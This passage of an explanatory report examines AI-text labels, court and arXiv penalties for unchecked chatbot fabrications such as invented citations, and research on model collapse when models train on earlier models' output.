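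The assumption was often wrong in that experiment, but it would be roughly right under the EU rule, at least where publishers label only unreviewed text. A newspaper that voluntarily labels a carefully checked article would still unfairly lose trust.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had written it, and told a third nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

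The two results may differ because a headline gives readers little besides the label to judge by, while an argument gives them reasons to weigh. Calling the AI an "expert" may also have offset some of the distrust. A government report is more like the policy messages than the headlines, so an AI label on such a report might change readers' opinions very little.

Neither experiment measured whether readers opened the cited source, the reaction that would do most to stop a fabrication. A label that left readers' opinions unchanged could still be worthwhile if it made a few more of them check. A label could also lower trust generally without prompting anyone to look up a reference.

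### Whether labels help readers and developers

The main argument for labels is that people can adjust their trust if they know where a text came from. Russell's newspaper sample gives this some support. Reviewers found hallucinated claims far more often in the articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated, so a reader who trusted those articles less would be right on average. But more than half of them contained no such claim, so a reader who discounted them all equally would also lose true information.

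A detector applied those labels whether or not the newspaper wanted them, whereas voluntary labels appear only when an author chooses to disclose. An author who describes how they used a chatbot has probably thought about its errors, and may be more likely to have checked the references than one who used a chatbot without saying so. If so, the disclosed text is safer, and readers who distrust it because of the label are penalising the more careful author. Authors have reason to expect this distrust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reported 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who didn't.

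A more specific statement might reduce that penalty. A publisher could write, for example, "A model drafted this report, and two named people opened every source." This gives readers something to rely on and gives the two people a reason to open the sources. The EU code allows publishers to record the nature of the review but doesn't require it. None of the experiments described here tested such wording, so readers may react only to the word "AI".

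Developers could use labels to exclude machine-written pages from pretraining data or give them less weight. Watermarks are more useful to developers than to readers because a company can run its own detector over billions of pages without relying on anyone to disclose AI use honestly. But it would also need access to its competitors' detectors, and most AI text published before August 2026 will have no watermark.

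Knowing a text's origin would help a developer prevent model collapse, but it would do little to help them find particular falsehoods. A developer who removed every watermarked page would discard accurate translations and keep Elsevier's made-up formatting example, which has no watermark.

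## Author accountability and whether it changes behaviour

Accountability rules apply whether or not an author discloses AI use. Whoever signs a text is responsible for its content, including anything a model added.

### Who answers for a text

In US federal courts, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates chatbots. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every filing. By filing it, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a New York court's ruling that lawyers may use generative AI but must verify facts and citations. The judge in *Versant Funding*, the Florida case in which one lawyer signed what another had drafted with AI, wrote that lawyers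 can't delegate this check to "AI, computers, robots, or any other form of technology".

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors not to list a chatbot as an author because it can't be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. The human authors are responsible for whatever the chatbot contributed. In 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material, so a reporter there should check a quotation supplied by a chatbot as carefully as an anonymous tip.

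An AI system can't pay a fine, lose a licence or apologise to a person it has misquoted. If a journal accepted one as an author, nobody would answer for its share of the paper.

### Fines, fees and suspensions

The two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* and their firm paid a $5,000 fine in 2023, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions*. Fines on individual lawyers stayed small for some time. In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) reviewed federal cases under Rule 11 and found fines from $250 to $7,500.

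The largest sums courts order lawyers to pay are usually the other side's legal fees. In July 2025 a Florida court ordered a lawyer who had misused AI in four related cases to pay his opponents $85,567.75. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon, two orders from December 2025 and March 2026 cost two lawyers $110,204.38, of which only $15,500 was a penalty. The court also dismissed the claims, which can punish a client who never saw the brief. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 in December 2025.

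Some penalties are not financial. Vaquill lists a Colorado lawyer suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest on probation, and two lawyers whom a federal appeals court suspended from practising before it for six months. A Pennsylvania judge ordered one lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a "lesson" and another to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

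Outside the courts, the consequences depend on contracts, employers and journals. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee for the Australian report. The Ars Technica reporter lost his job, and *Cureus* retracted the paper that had cited the made-up eyelid disease. A writer can't easily predict such penalties, which probably makes them less of a deterrent.

### arXiv's one-year ban

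arXiv used to rely mainly on its authors' fear of embarrassment. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that the early users were professional researchers who knew their colleagues would notice bad work.

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a formal penalty in a post on the social network X. It applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model produced. Dietterich (2026) gave as examples hallucinated references and comments left behind by the model, such as an instruction to fill in a table with real numbers. The penalty is a one-year ban from arXiv, after which a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept the author's papers before they can be posted there.

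Ars Technica (2026) understood the requirement for peer-reviewed work after a suspension to be permanent. Sigurðsson described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the suspension. Depending on the offence, arXiv may then ask for peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts the restriction after three such submissions. FlowingData (2026), a statistics blog that supports the ban, suggested putting the terms on arXiv's own site instead of leaving them on X. The conflicting accounts of how long the restriction lasts are a good reason to do so.

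All co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to be listed. Adding someone without their knowledge is itself misconduct, and arXiv would generally refer it to the institutions concerned. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the collaboration to find and punish that member, though arXiv may also suspend the person.

Software flags suspect papers, and readers can file complaints. Moderators then verify the evidence, and authors can appeal before a ban becomes final, according to TechSpot. When a critic on X predicted that arXiv would mostly punish people without connections, Dietterich agreed that both the software and the moderators could be biased and invited researchers to study them.

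A leftover comment is stronger evidence of unchecked model output than an invented reference is. The comment shows that a model wrote part of the paper and that nobody read it properly. An invented reference may have come from another paper or from Google Scholar, as "Education governance and datafication" probably did in some cases. Dietterich's announcement makes authors responsible for errors however they arose, but reserves the ban for unchecked model output. The Nebraska Supreme Court avoided this problem in *State v. Smith* because a lawyer has to verify a citation wherever she found it. arXiv could do the same by penalising any citation of a nonexistent work, though it would need to decide how to treat honest misprints.

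### Whether penalties deter

Rodriguez draws on deterrence theory, in which a punishment works better if it is more certain, more severe and faster. A rough calculation shows how the first two interact. Suppose that checking a brief takes $500 of a lawyer's time, that an unchecked brief has an even chance of containing a fabrication, and that courts catch and fine one in ten of those that do. With a $5,000 fine, the average cost of not checking is

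0.5 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $250

A lawyer who cared only about money wouldn't check. A penalty as large as the one in *Couvrette* would raise the average cost of not checking to about $5,500. But if courts caught half of the fabrications instead of a tenth, even the $5,000 fine would cost $1,250 on average, so better detection could make checking worthwhile without heavier fines.

Penalties seem to be low on average. ComplexDiscovery (2026) puts the American total for the first quarter of 2026 at about $145,000. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) counts more than 220 federal cases in the same quarter, so the average is at most about $660 per case. Lawyers also risk their reputations and clients. But no penalty can deter someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases, or that the answer at the top of a search page was written by a chatbot.

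Several judges think the fines have failed. One in Indiana wrote in May 2025 that penalties on other lawyers "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent", and one in Washington State said much the same that November. Their view is some evidence, but the sanctions cases they see involve only lawyers whom earlier fines didn't deter, not those who read about *Mata* and started checking every citation.

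Rodriguez and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, also point to the rising number of cases. That number depends on three things:

known cases = AI-drafted filings × share containing a fabrication × share of those that courts notice

Known cases can increase even when penalties are working well. If AI-drafted filings triple and courts become twice as likely to notice a fabrication, the number of known cases rises sixfold. If penalties also halve the share of filings with a fabrication, the number still triples. AI use has become common, with 54% of lawyers at private American firms using generative AI for at least one purpose at work, according to a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites. Judges have also learned what to look for. The graph that Liu and colleagues use also shows the cumulative number of filings, which couldn't fall even if no lawyer ever cited a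 fake case again.

The quarterly decline in cases recorded in Charlotin's database during 2026 is also weak evidence that penalties work, since models improved over the same period. To separate these causes, researchers would need a rate, such as fabrications per 1,000 filings, from before and after a change in penalties.

Some judges have tried to prevent fabrications with standing orders that require lawyers to disclose AI use. Raymond Brescia, a law professor whom Rodriguez discusses, thinks such rules complement sanctions because they take effect before the damage is done. Joseph Tiano, who runs Legal Decoder, told Bloomberg Government that bankruptcy courts have issued few orders on AI partly because their version of Rule 11 already imposes duties on lawyers. An extra certificate might remind busy lawyers to check their filings, or they might sign it without checking. Researchers could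 find out by comparing fabrication rates in courts with and without such orders, but they don't appear to have done so. The comparison of journals by He and Bu didn't measure errors.

arXiv's ban would be easier to evaluate because it began on a known date and other archives could serve as a comparison. Using Zhao and colleagues' estimates of the share of references that are invented, researchers could calculate

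effect = (arXiv after − arXiv before) − (other archive after − other archive before)

If arXiv's share fell from 0.40% to 0.25% while the other archive's fell from 0.20% to 0.15%, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of 0.10 percentage points. Better models should lower both shares, so subtracting one change from the other removes much of the models' influence. The calculation would have to include rejected manuscripts, because otherwise stricter screening by arXiv would look like greater care by authors. Zhao's data end in August 2025, nine months too early for this comparison.

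For now there are only figures for total submissions. arXiv received more than 30,000 in March 2026, before the ban, and 40,363 in September. On 1 October it limited every author to two submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Allowing for the extra day in October, submissions rose by less than 1% from September, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to credit the limit with the slowdown, and none of these figures measures fabrications.

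Even if a ban deters no one, it can still work by keeping out the people who cause most of the trouble. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Dietterich says that a relatively small proportion of authors submit a large number of low-quality papers. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told *Nature* that he has informal evidence of the same pattern. But invented references are less concentrated among a few authors than low-quality papers are, and newcomers are especially likely to cite them. A newcomer who posts one paper may never have heard of the rule and won't lose much from a year's ban.

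Enforcement also takes a lot of work. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, points out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that thousands of manuscripts a year may qualify for a ban, and that staff would have to judge each one and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, authors have little reason to worry. Suppose arXiv checked every reference list with software as accurate as İlter's, which flagged 0.5% of the references it should have passed. If those errors were randomly distributed, about 18% of papers with 40 genuine references would get at least one false flag. At September's volume, moderators would have to clear about 7,000 falsely flagged papers a month.

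### Whether the author should carry the duty alone

The author usually knows where a reference came from and can check it before anyone relies on it. Looking up a title takes a minute or two. Dietterich told *Nature* that if authors skip such simple checks, he wonders what else they aren't checking. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin supports the ban because research's many rules are little enforced, and she expects it to affect mainly paper mills. Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI tools for peer review, objects that a banned researcher will publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to host the work.

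Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026) describes a vocal minority of academics who want to write research with AI without being penalised for hallucinated claims. Although there are better objections to penalties, this one is hard to defend because it would leave the people best placed to check the claims with no reason to do so.

Lawyers in several cases have told judges that they lacked the time to check their citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations, which would take about 83 hours to check at five minutes each. But lack of time is a weak excuse for a lawyer whose client is paying for the work, particularly if AI saved hours of drafting.

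People without lawyers have a stronger case. Liu and colleagues note that commercial legal databases routinely charge up to $100 per query, and that the free ones are incomplete. So someone who can't find a case in a free database doesn't know whether it is invented. Software has the same difficulty, and one of the models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 65.9% of the citations that CourtListener didn't hold. The free Canadian database CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001, so a tribunal there could reasonably expect people to do "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't expect the same of everyone who appears before them.

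Paying for a specialist tool doesn't remove the need to check its output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some advertised as hallucination-free, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted copying propositions from an AI tool on Westlaw without confirming them.

Another objection is that blame often falls on junior staff. In *Garner v. Kadince*, the two lawyers responsible filed the petition without reading it, but *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) records that the firm dismissed the law clerk who had prepared it. Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, though courts vary in how they divide the penalty. The Illinois court fined the firm five times as much as the lawyer. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes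 a case in which the court spared a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and made the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, pay $2,500 himself. Sparing such firms gives others a reason to train their staff, but not to relax the deadlines that leave staff too little time to check.

A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but sanctioned only two of them, for $3,000. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

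Some courts now expect lawyers to catch fabrications in their opponents' filings too. A member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope". Opponents also aren't always a reliable check. One judge removed lawyers after learning that both sides had used AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). Peer reviewers are no more dependable, since they seldom check references thoroughly.

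### Moving part of the work elsewhere

The State Bar of California has proposed explicitly requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. This would clarify lawyers' existing duty but would not extend it to anyone else.

In their article on automated checking, Liu and colleagues propose that courts screen documents at or before filing, explain the risks of AI to people without lawyers, and provide free access to case law. Their tests show that clerks would still have to review the results. A system built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors the researchers planted in legal briefs or took from model output, but its combined score for recall and precision, 55%, implies that only about 41% of its flags were right. That share would be lower in real filings, where errors are rarer.

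Liu and colleagues also want AI developers to build citation checks into free chatbots, or have the chatbots decline legal work they can't do reliably. One change by a developer would protect millions of users, including those who have never heard of *Mata*. The change wouldn't affect models that people run on their own computers, and a developer can't see what a user does with a draft.

Some publishers already look up every reference before accepting a paper, and others could do the same. A sensible division would make publishers, courts and developers responsible for confirming that sources exist, because software can do most of this work with little effort. Authors would remain responsible for whether a source supports their claim, since they should have read it. They would also need to answer for anything the software missed, or they might stop checking sources themselves.

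### Correcting the record

Punishing an author doesn't correct the text. The lawyer in Brinsa's account learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist, then submitted a correction that removed only the quotation marks and left in his inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

In journals, an author should report the error, and the ICMJE expects the editors to promptly publish a notice that details the changes and cites the original article. A lawyer can withdraw or amend a filing, but only a court can change an order based on it. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial court issued an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared and that relied on nonexistent cases. The wife had to keep litigating to expose the error, which came to light on appeal.

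A notice on a journal's website reaches people who visit the page later, but not those who have already downloaded the paper or copied a reference from it. An Arizona court addressed this problem in August 2025 by ordering a lawyer to notify the judges to whom she had attributed fictitious decisions. Journals could likewise write to researchers whose papers cite a corrected article, because citation indexes already list those papers. Invented works are harder to correct because there is no original to attach a notice to. Williamson can't retract an article he never wrote, and removing it from the record would require a separate correction to each of the 137 papers known to cite it.

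The rules can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. Under Rule 11, a party seeking sanctions must first give its opponent 21 days to withdraw the filing. This grace period rewards quick withdrawal, but the judge may never hear about the fabrication, and the lawyer can make the same mistake in the next case. Rodriguez wants to abolish the grace period for AI fabrications and let judges award legal fees even when they raise the matter themselves, which would pay opponents for finding fake cases. Abolishing it would remove the reward for withdrawing quickly, so courts could instead keep the protection for lawyers who tell the judge what happened.

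arXiv's rule has a similar weakness. An author who discovers an invented reference in their own posted paper and reports it may risk a year's ban, whereas one who says nothing will probably never be caught. Neither Dietterich's announcement nor Sigurðsson's account in July mentions leniency for authors who come forward.

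## Theory and experiments on training models with model output

Uncorrected fabrications can end up in the training data of later models. Since at least 2023, researchers have experimented with training models on earlier models' output, which they call synthetic data. Most of this work is about model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety that can result. In the simplest version of the problem, the synthetic data is a list of numbers.

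### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose the original data follow a bell curve. A bell curve is defined by two numbers, its centre and its variance (how widely the values spread), so a model of the data is just an estimate of those two numbers. A researcher draws 100 values from the original curve and estimates a second curve from them, then draws 100 values from the second curve to estimate a third, and so on, without returning to the original data.

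The standard method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the values from their own average. This comes out slightly too small. If the true variance is σ², the values lie an average squared distance of σ² from the true centre. But their own average misses the true centre by a squared distance of σ²/*n* on average, where *n* is the number of values, and it always misses towards the values in the sample. Measuring from it takes that much off:

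expected new variance = σ² − σ²/*n* = (1 − 1/*n*) × σ²

With 100 values, the variance is expected to shrink by 1% per round, which leaves about 37% of the original after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰). Over those rounds the mean also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of an original standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the expected variance stays the same in every round. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the rounds continue. The curve narrows in most runs, but it becomes so wide in a few that the average variance doesn't change. After 100 rounds the median run has about 36% of its original variance, and after 1,000 rounds it has less than 0.01%.

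*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that a single run matters more than the average over many runs, because a developer can train only one series of models, not thousands. The uncorrected estimate also looks worse by that standard, since its median run keeps about 13% of the variance after 100 rounds, compared with an average of 37%.

Rare values disappear first. In the original curve, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre, so a sample of 100 has a 76% chance of containing none. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, values that far from the centre occur about once in 1.4 million draws, assuming the centre hasn't moved. Values more than one original standard deviation from the centre only fall from 32% of draws to 10%.

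Facts and names are more like separate items on a list. If an item makes up one in 1,000 of the original text, a sample of 1,000 misses it 37% of the time, and a model that simply copies the sample's proportions will then never produce it again. An item ten times as common has about one chance in 23,000 of vanishing in that round. Shumailov and colleagues show that after enough rounds only one item remains, and that each item's chance of being the one left equals its original share. A false statement that began with 5% of the text would therefore be the only statement left in about one run out of 20 and disappear in the rest.

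All of this depends on drawing no new values from the original curve. If ten of every 100 values came from it, the expected variance would level off at about 95% of its original value.

### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They took the already trained model and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The resulting model read each block of 64 tokens in the collection and wrote the next 64, producing an artificial collection of the same size. The next model learned from that collection and wrote another. They continued for nine generations after the first and repeated the experiment five times.

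The researchers scored each model by its perplexity on real articles it hadn't seen. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after training on the real articles. When the researchers kept none of the original text, later generations did worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor. The models that received original text trained for ten passes instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

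Even the worst of these scores is well below 115, so the later models still predicted Wikipedia articles better than the untrained one. Their writing was poor, though. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Falsehoods also appeared before any collapse began. The first model, trained only on real articles, described an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century".

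The researchers suspected that repetition might be causing the decline, so they penalised repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled compared with the original set-up. But they also generated the text with beam search, which favours highly probable continuations and so discards unusual wording before the next model is trained. Ordinary random sampling would probably have preserved more variety.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

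Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most earlier studies trained each model only on the latest output, in effect deleting all earlier data. On the real web, old pages remain when models write new ones. They compared replacing the data each time with keeping all of it and adding each model's output.

Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of several inputs. The first model learns from *T* real examples with *d* inputs each, and its answers contain random noise with variance σ². Its expected error is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). Each later model learns from answers that earlier models supplied, with fresh noise added. After *n* rounds,

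error when replacing = *n* × first-round error

error when adding = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × first-round error

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. Its terms shrink quickly because round *i* supplies only a share 1/*i* of the data, and squaring the error turns that share into 1/*i*². After 100 rounds, replacing the data multiplies the error by 100, while adding to the data multiplies it by 1.63.

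The bound holds under restrictive assumptions. The true relationship must be linear, with normally distributed noise and independent inputs of equal spread, and *T* must be at least *d* + 2. Every round reuses the same inputs, adds the same number of examples, has the same amount of noise and keeps all earlier data, including the original. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also examined a compromise in which the dataset grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, reaching about 5.2 times the first-round error after 100 rounds. The growing dataset therefore slows the decline, but stopping it requires keeping the old data.

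They then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The table shows each model's loss on stories it hadn't seen, where lower is better. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and a low setting makes it stick to the most likely ones.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, adding | Round 4, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
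| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Low temperature made replacement far more damaging, which supports the suspicion about beam search. When the team replaced the stories but enlarged the synthetic set to match the growing accumulated dataset, the loss of the first model in the table still rose to 2.18.

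The later models also trained for longer, so the slight improvement from adding data doesn't show that synthetic stories are as good as the originals. In another test, the team used a fifth of the original stories. One pass over them gave a loss of 2.56, and four rounds of adding synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28. Repeating the original stories alone worked better, with three passes reaching 1.99 after less training.

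Adding data also worked less well for pictures. The team trained a simple image generator on photographs of celebrities' faces, and its error kept rising, though much more slowly than when they replaced the data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories mostly disappeared. The model retained the ability to produce glasses, since it still reproduced them when the researchers gave it a photograph of someone wearing them.

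### When a small share of synthetic data limits progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion, also starting from linear regression. They consider one round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. In the simplest case, with far more examples than inputs,

error ≈ σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² measures how far the synthetic answers depart from the real relationship. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second doesn't depend on *n*, so it sets a floor that extra data can't lower unless the synthetic share falls towards zero.

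According to the abstract, a synthetic share as small as 1% can cause collapse. Suppose σ² and *c*² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs.

| Examples | Error with real data only | Error with 1% synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |

With 10,000 examples, the difference would be too small to notice. With 100 million, the model trained on the mixture has about 100 times the error it could have had, but that error is still 100 times smaller than with 10,000. "Collapse" here means that the model stops improving, not that its output degrades into lists of jackrabbits.

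Dohmatob and colleagues found such plateaus in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Their evidence from language is weaker. When they trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on simple stories, making a moderate share of the stories synthetic slowed the improvement from extra data. They expect a plateau eventually but didn't observe one.

They also tested whether larger models perform better, using only synthetic stories. Deeper models did better with fewer than about 10 billion tokens of training text and worse with more than about 30 billion. In their theory too, the effect of size depends on the amount of data and how bad the synthetic part is.

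### How both results can be right

In the regression studied by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model's answers are wrong only because it learned from a limited, noisy sample, so larger batches make both the first model and its synthetic answers more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues instead keep *c*² fixed as the dataset grows, as if the synthetic data came from a source with a permanent bias. Language models probably make both kinds of error. More human text should make a model more accurate on an obscure subject, but more of a chatbot's output won't correct its tendency to guess at references.

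The word "synthetic" also has different meanings. For Dohmatob and colleagues, it means any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. Human forum posts would count as synthetic if the test data were textbooks. Developers have always trained on much mismatched human text, and their models have kept improving, so either the floor is low or they haven't reached it. The result is therefore a warning about poor data in general, including AI-drafted text.

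The two teams also compare their models with different baselines. Under the assumptions of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the error after ten rounds of adding data is about 1.55 times the first-round error. That is close to its upper limit, so they would say that the model hasn't collapsed. But if all ten batches had been real and large, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of the first-round error. The model's error is therefore about 15 times what it would have been with real data, and the nine synthetic batches have brought no benefit. Anyone who defines collapse as the failure of extra data to help would say that the model has collapsed.

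*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) argues that, across the field, researchers can look at the same results and disagree about whether collapse occurred. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), notes that Schaeffer and colleagues count at least eight definitions of the term. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on adding data, so he isn't neutral, but the complaint is hard to dispute.

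Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early model collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late model collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows without limit. They list three other uses: output that converges on one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of quirks that earlier models introduced. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* defines a model as collapsed if, after endless rounds of training, it is almost certain to remain at least some fixed distance from the truth even when its samples are very large.

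Schaeffer and colleagues want researchers to report a "model collapse profile" that shows separately each way a model got worse, and they don't argue for any one definition of collapse. The face generator's profile, for instance, would show a slow rise in error and a marked loss of rare details, which would be more useful than a verdict on whether it had collapsed.

### When a model's guesses come back as evidence

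Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study a problem closer to fabrication. They ask whether a system can learn to produce only valid new items if its own mistakes may come back to it unmarked.

They treat this as a game. An opponent secretly chooses a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a known list. In each round the opponent shows the generator an example, and the generator answers with a string. The generator wins if, from some round onwards, every string it produces is valid and new. In the replay version, the opponent may also show the generator any of the generator's earlier answers, including wrong ones.

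One of the proofs uses whole numbers as the strings. One possible language contains all the positive numbers. Each of the others contains the numbers from 1 up to some limit, plus zero and all the negative numbers. Suppose the generator has seen 1 to 50 and answers with 51, which is right if every positive number is valid. The opponent then shows it 51. This could be a genuine example or the generator's own guess coming back, in which case the limit may be 50 and the guess was wrong. The opponent can continue with 52, 53 and so on, and the generator can't tell from the examples which language is the right one.

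Whether replay does any harm depends on what counts as winning:

| What the generator must do | Effect of replay |
|---|---|
| Succeed after a number of examples fixed in advance for the whole list | None |
| Succeed after a number of examples that may differ between languages | Can make a winnable game unwinnable, but not if the list is finite |
| Succeed eventually, however long it takes | None if the languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but harmful for some larger lists |
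| Eventually name a language that contains no invalid strings | Harmful even with only four languages on the list |

For one of the larger lists, a single replayed item is enough to defeat every possible generator.

The winning strategies are cautious. When the number of examples is fixed in advance, the generator can repeat the first example it saw until it has seen enough others. A more elaborate strategy ignores any example that matches one of the generator's own earlier answers. It also avoids producing the strings that would distinguish one language from another, so any such string that appears must be genuine. Similarly, if chatbots never guessed at titles, a title in print would be much better evidence that the paper existed.

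Racca and colleagues link the practice of ignoring earlier answers to watermarking and data cleaning. But in their setup, a worst-case adversary replays only exact copies of the generator's own answers. On the web, AI text comes from many models, and people paraphrase and edit it. The proofs show that replay can make learning impossible in principle, but they don't establish how often it would mislead a real model, and they don't cover the training process.

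### Filtering out synthetic text

If synthetic data limits how far error can fall, a developer could remove it or give it less weight. Dohmatob and colleagues analysed giving it less weight when the developer knows which examples are synthetic. They found that the best weight for those examples approaches zero as the dataset grows, so the developer should eventually discard them.

Web pages aren't labelled as human-written or model-generated. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic text in training data, reviews earlier experiments on collapse and finds that none offers a procedure for judging an unlabelled collection. Developers therefore have to use detectors, which make mistakes.

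The regression formula can be used to estimate roughly how much an imperfect detector could help. Suppose that a third of the pages are synthetic, and that the detector misses 27% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the human ones, which are roughly the error rates of Open Pangram, the free detector, on English test passages. Filtering then reduces the synthetic share from 33% to 12%. Because the floor depends on the square of the share, it falls to about 13% of its original value, so even a mediocre filter helps a lot. This assumes that the pages the detector misses are typical of synthetic text.

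False alarms also matter because they affect some kinds of writing more than others. Open Pangram's false alarms were far more common on pages that mixed English with another language than on pages only in English. A developer who removed every flagged page would lose much of an already uncommon kind of human writing, and model collapse destroys rare cases first.

Detectors don't check accuracy, so a developer worried about false references would do better to look up the references and remove those that match no real source, though that would be expensive for trillions of words.

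### How far the experiments resemble the web

Foffano's *Lost in Retraining*, an article from the physics institute ICTP, reports that most studies of models trained repeatedly on only their own output find that variety falls. The web differs from this setup in several ways, most of which should slow collapse.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep the original human data but never add more. This makes their set-up harsher than the web, where people are still writing. It is milder in another respect, since a company may replace much of its old training data when it builds a new model. In the bell-curve example, a modest supply of fresh values was enough to preserve most of the variance.

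People also choose which AI text to publish. *Technohybridism* (2026) contrasts the closed loop of the collapse experiments with a social loop, in which people or institutions select which text survives before it can become training data. If they discard bad drafts and correct errors, the published text contains information that the model didn't have. But they don't always select for truth. Zhao and colleagues followed suspect references from preprints into journals and found that most survived.

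The effect of having many models is less clear. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral for one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects. The models shared a pool of text that began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and added one answer to it. After 60 rounds, models had written 90% of the pool, and a numerical measure of the overall difference in meaning between the models' average answers had fallen from more than 20 to about 5. Each model's own answers had also become less varied.

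Keeping the original human posts in the pool throughout didn't preserve variety once their share became small. But the models read the pool without training on it, and they gave opinions on only one question. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) makes a more hopeful claim in its title. Three companies' models can become more alike and still preserve more variety than one model would.

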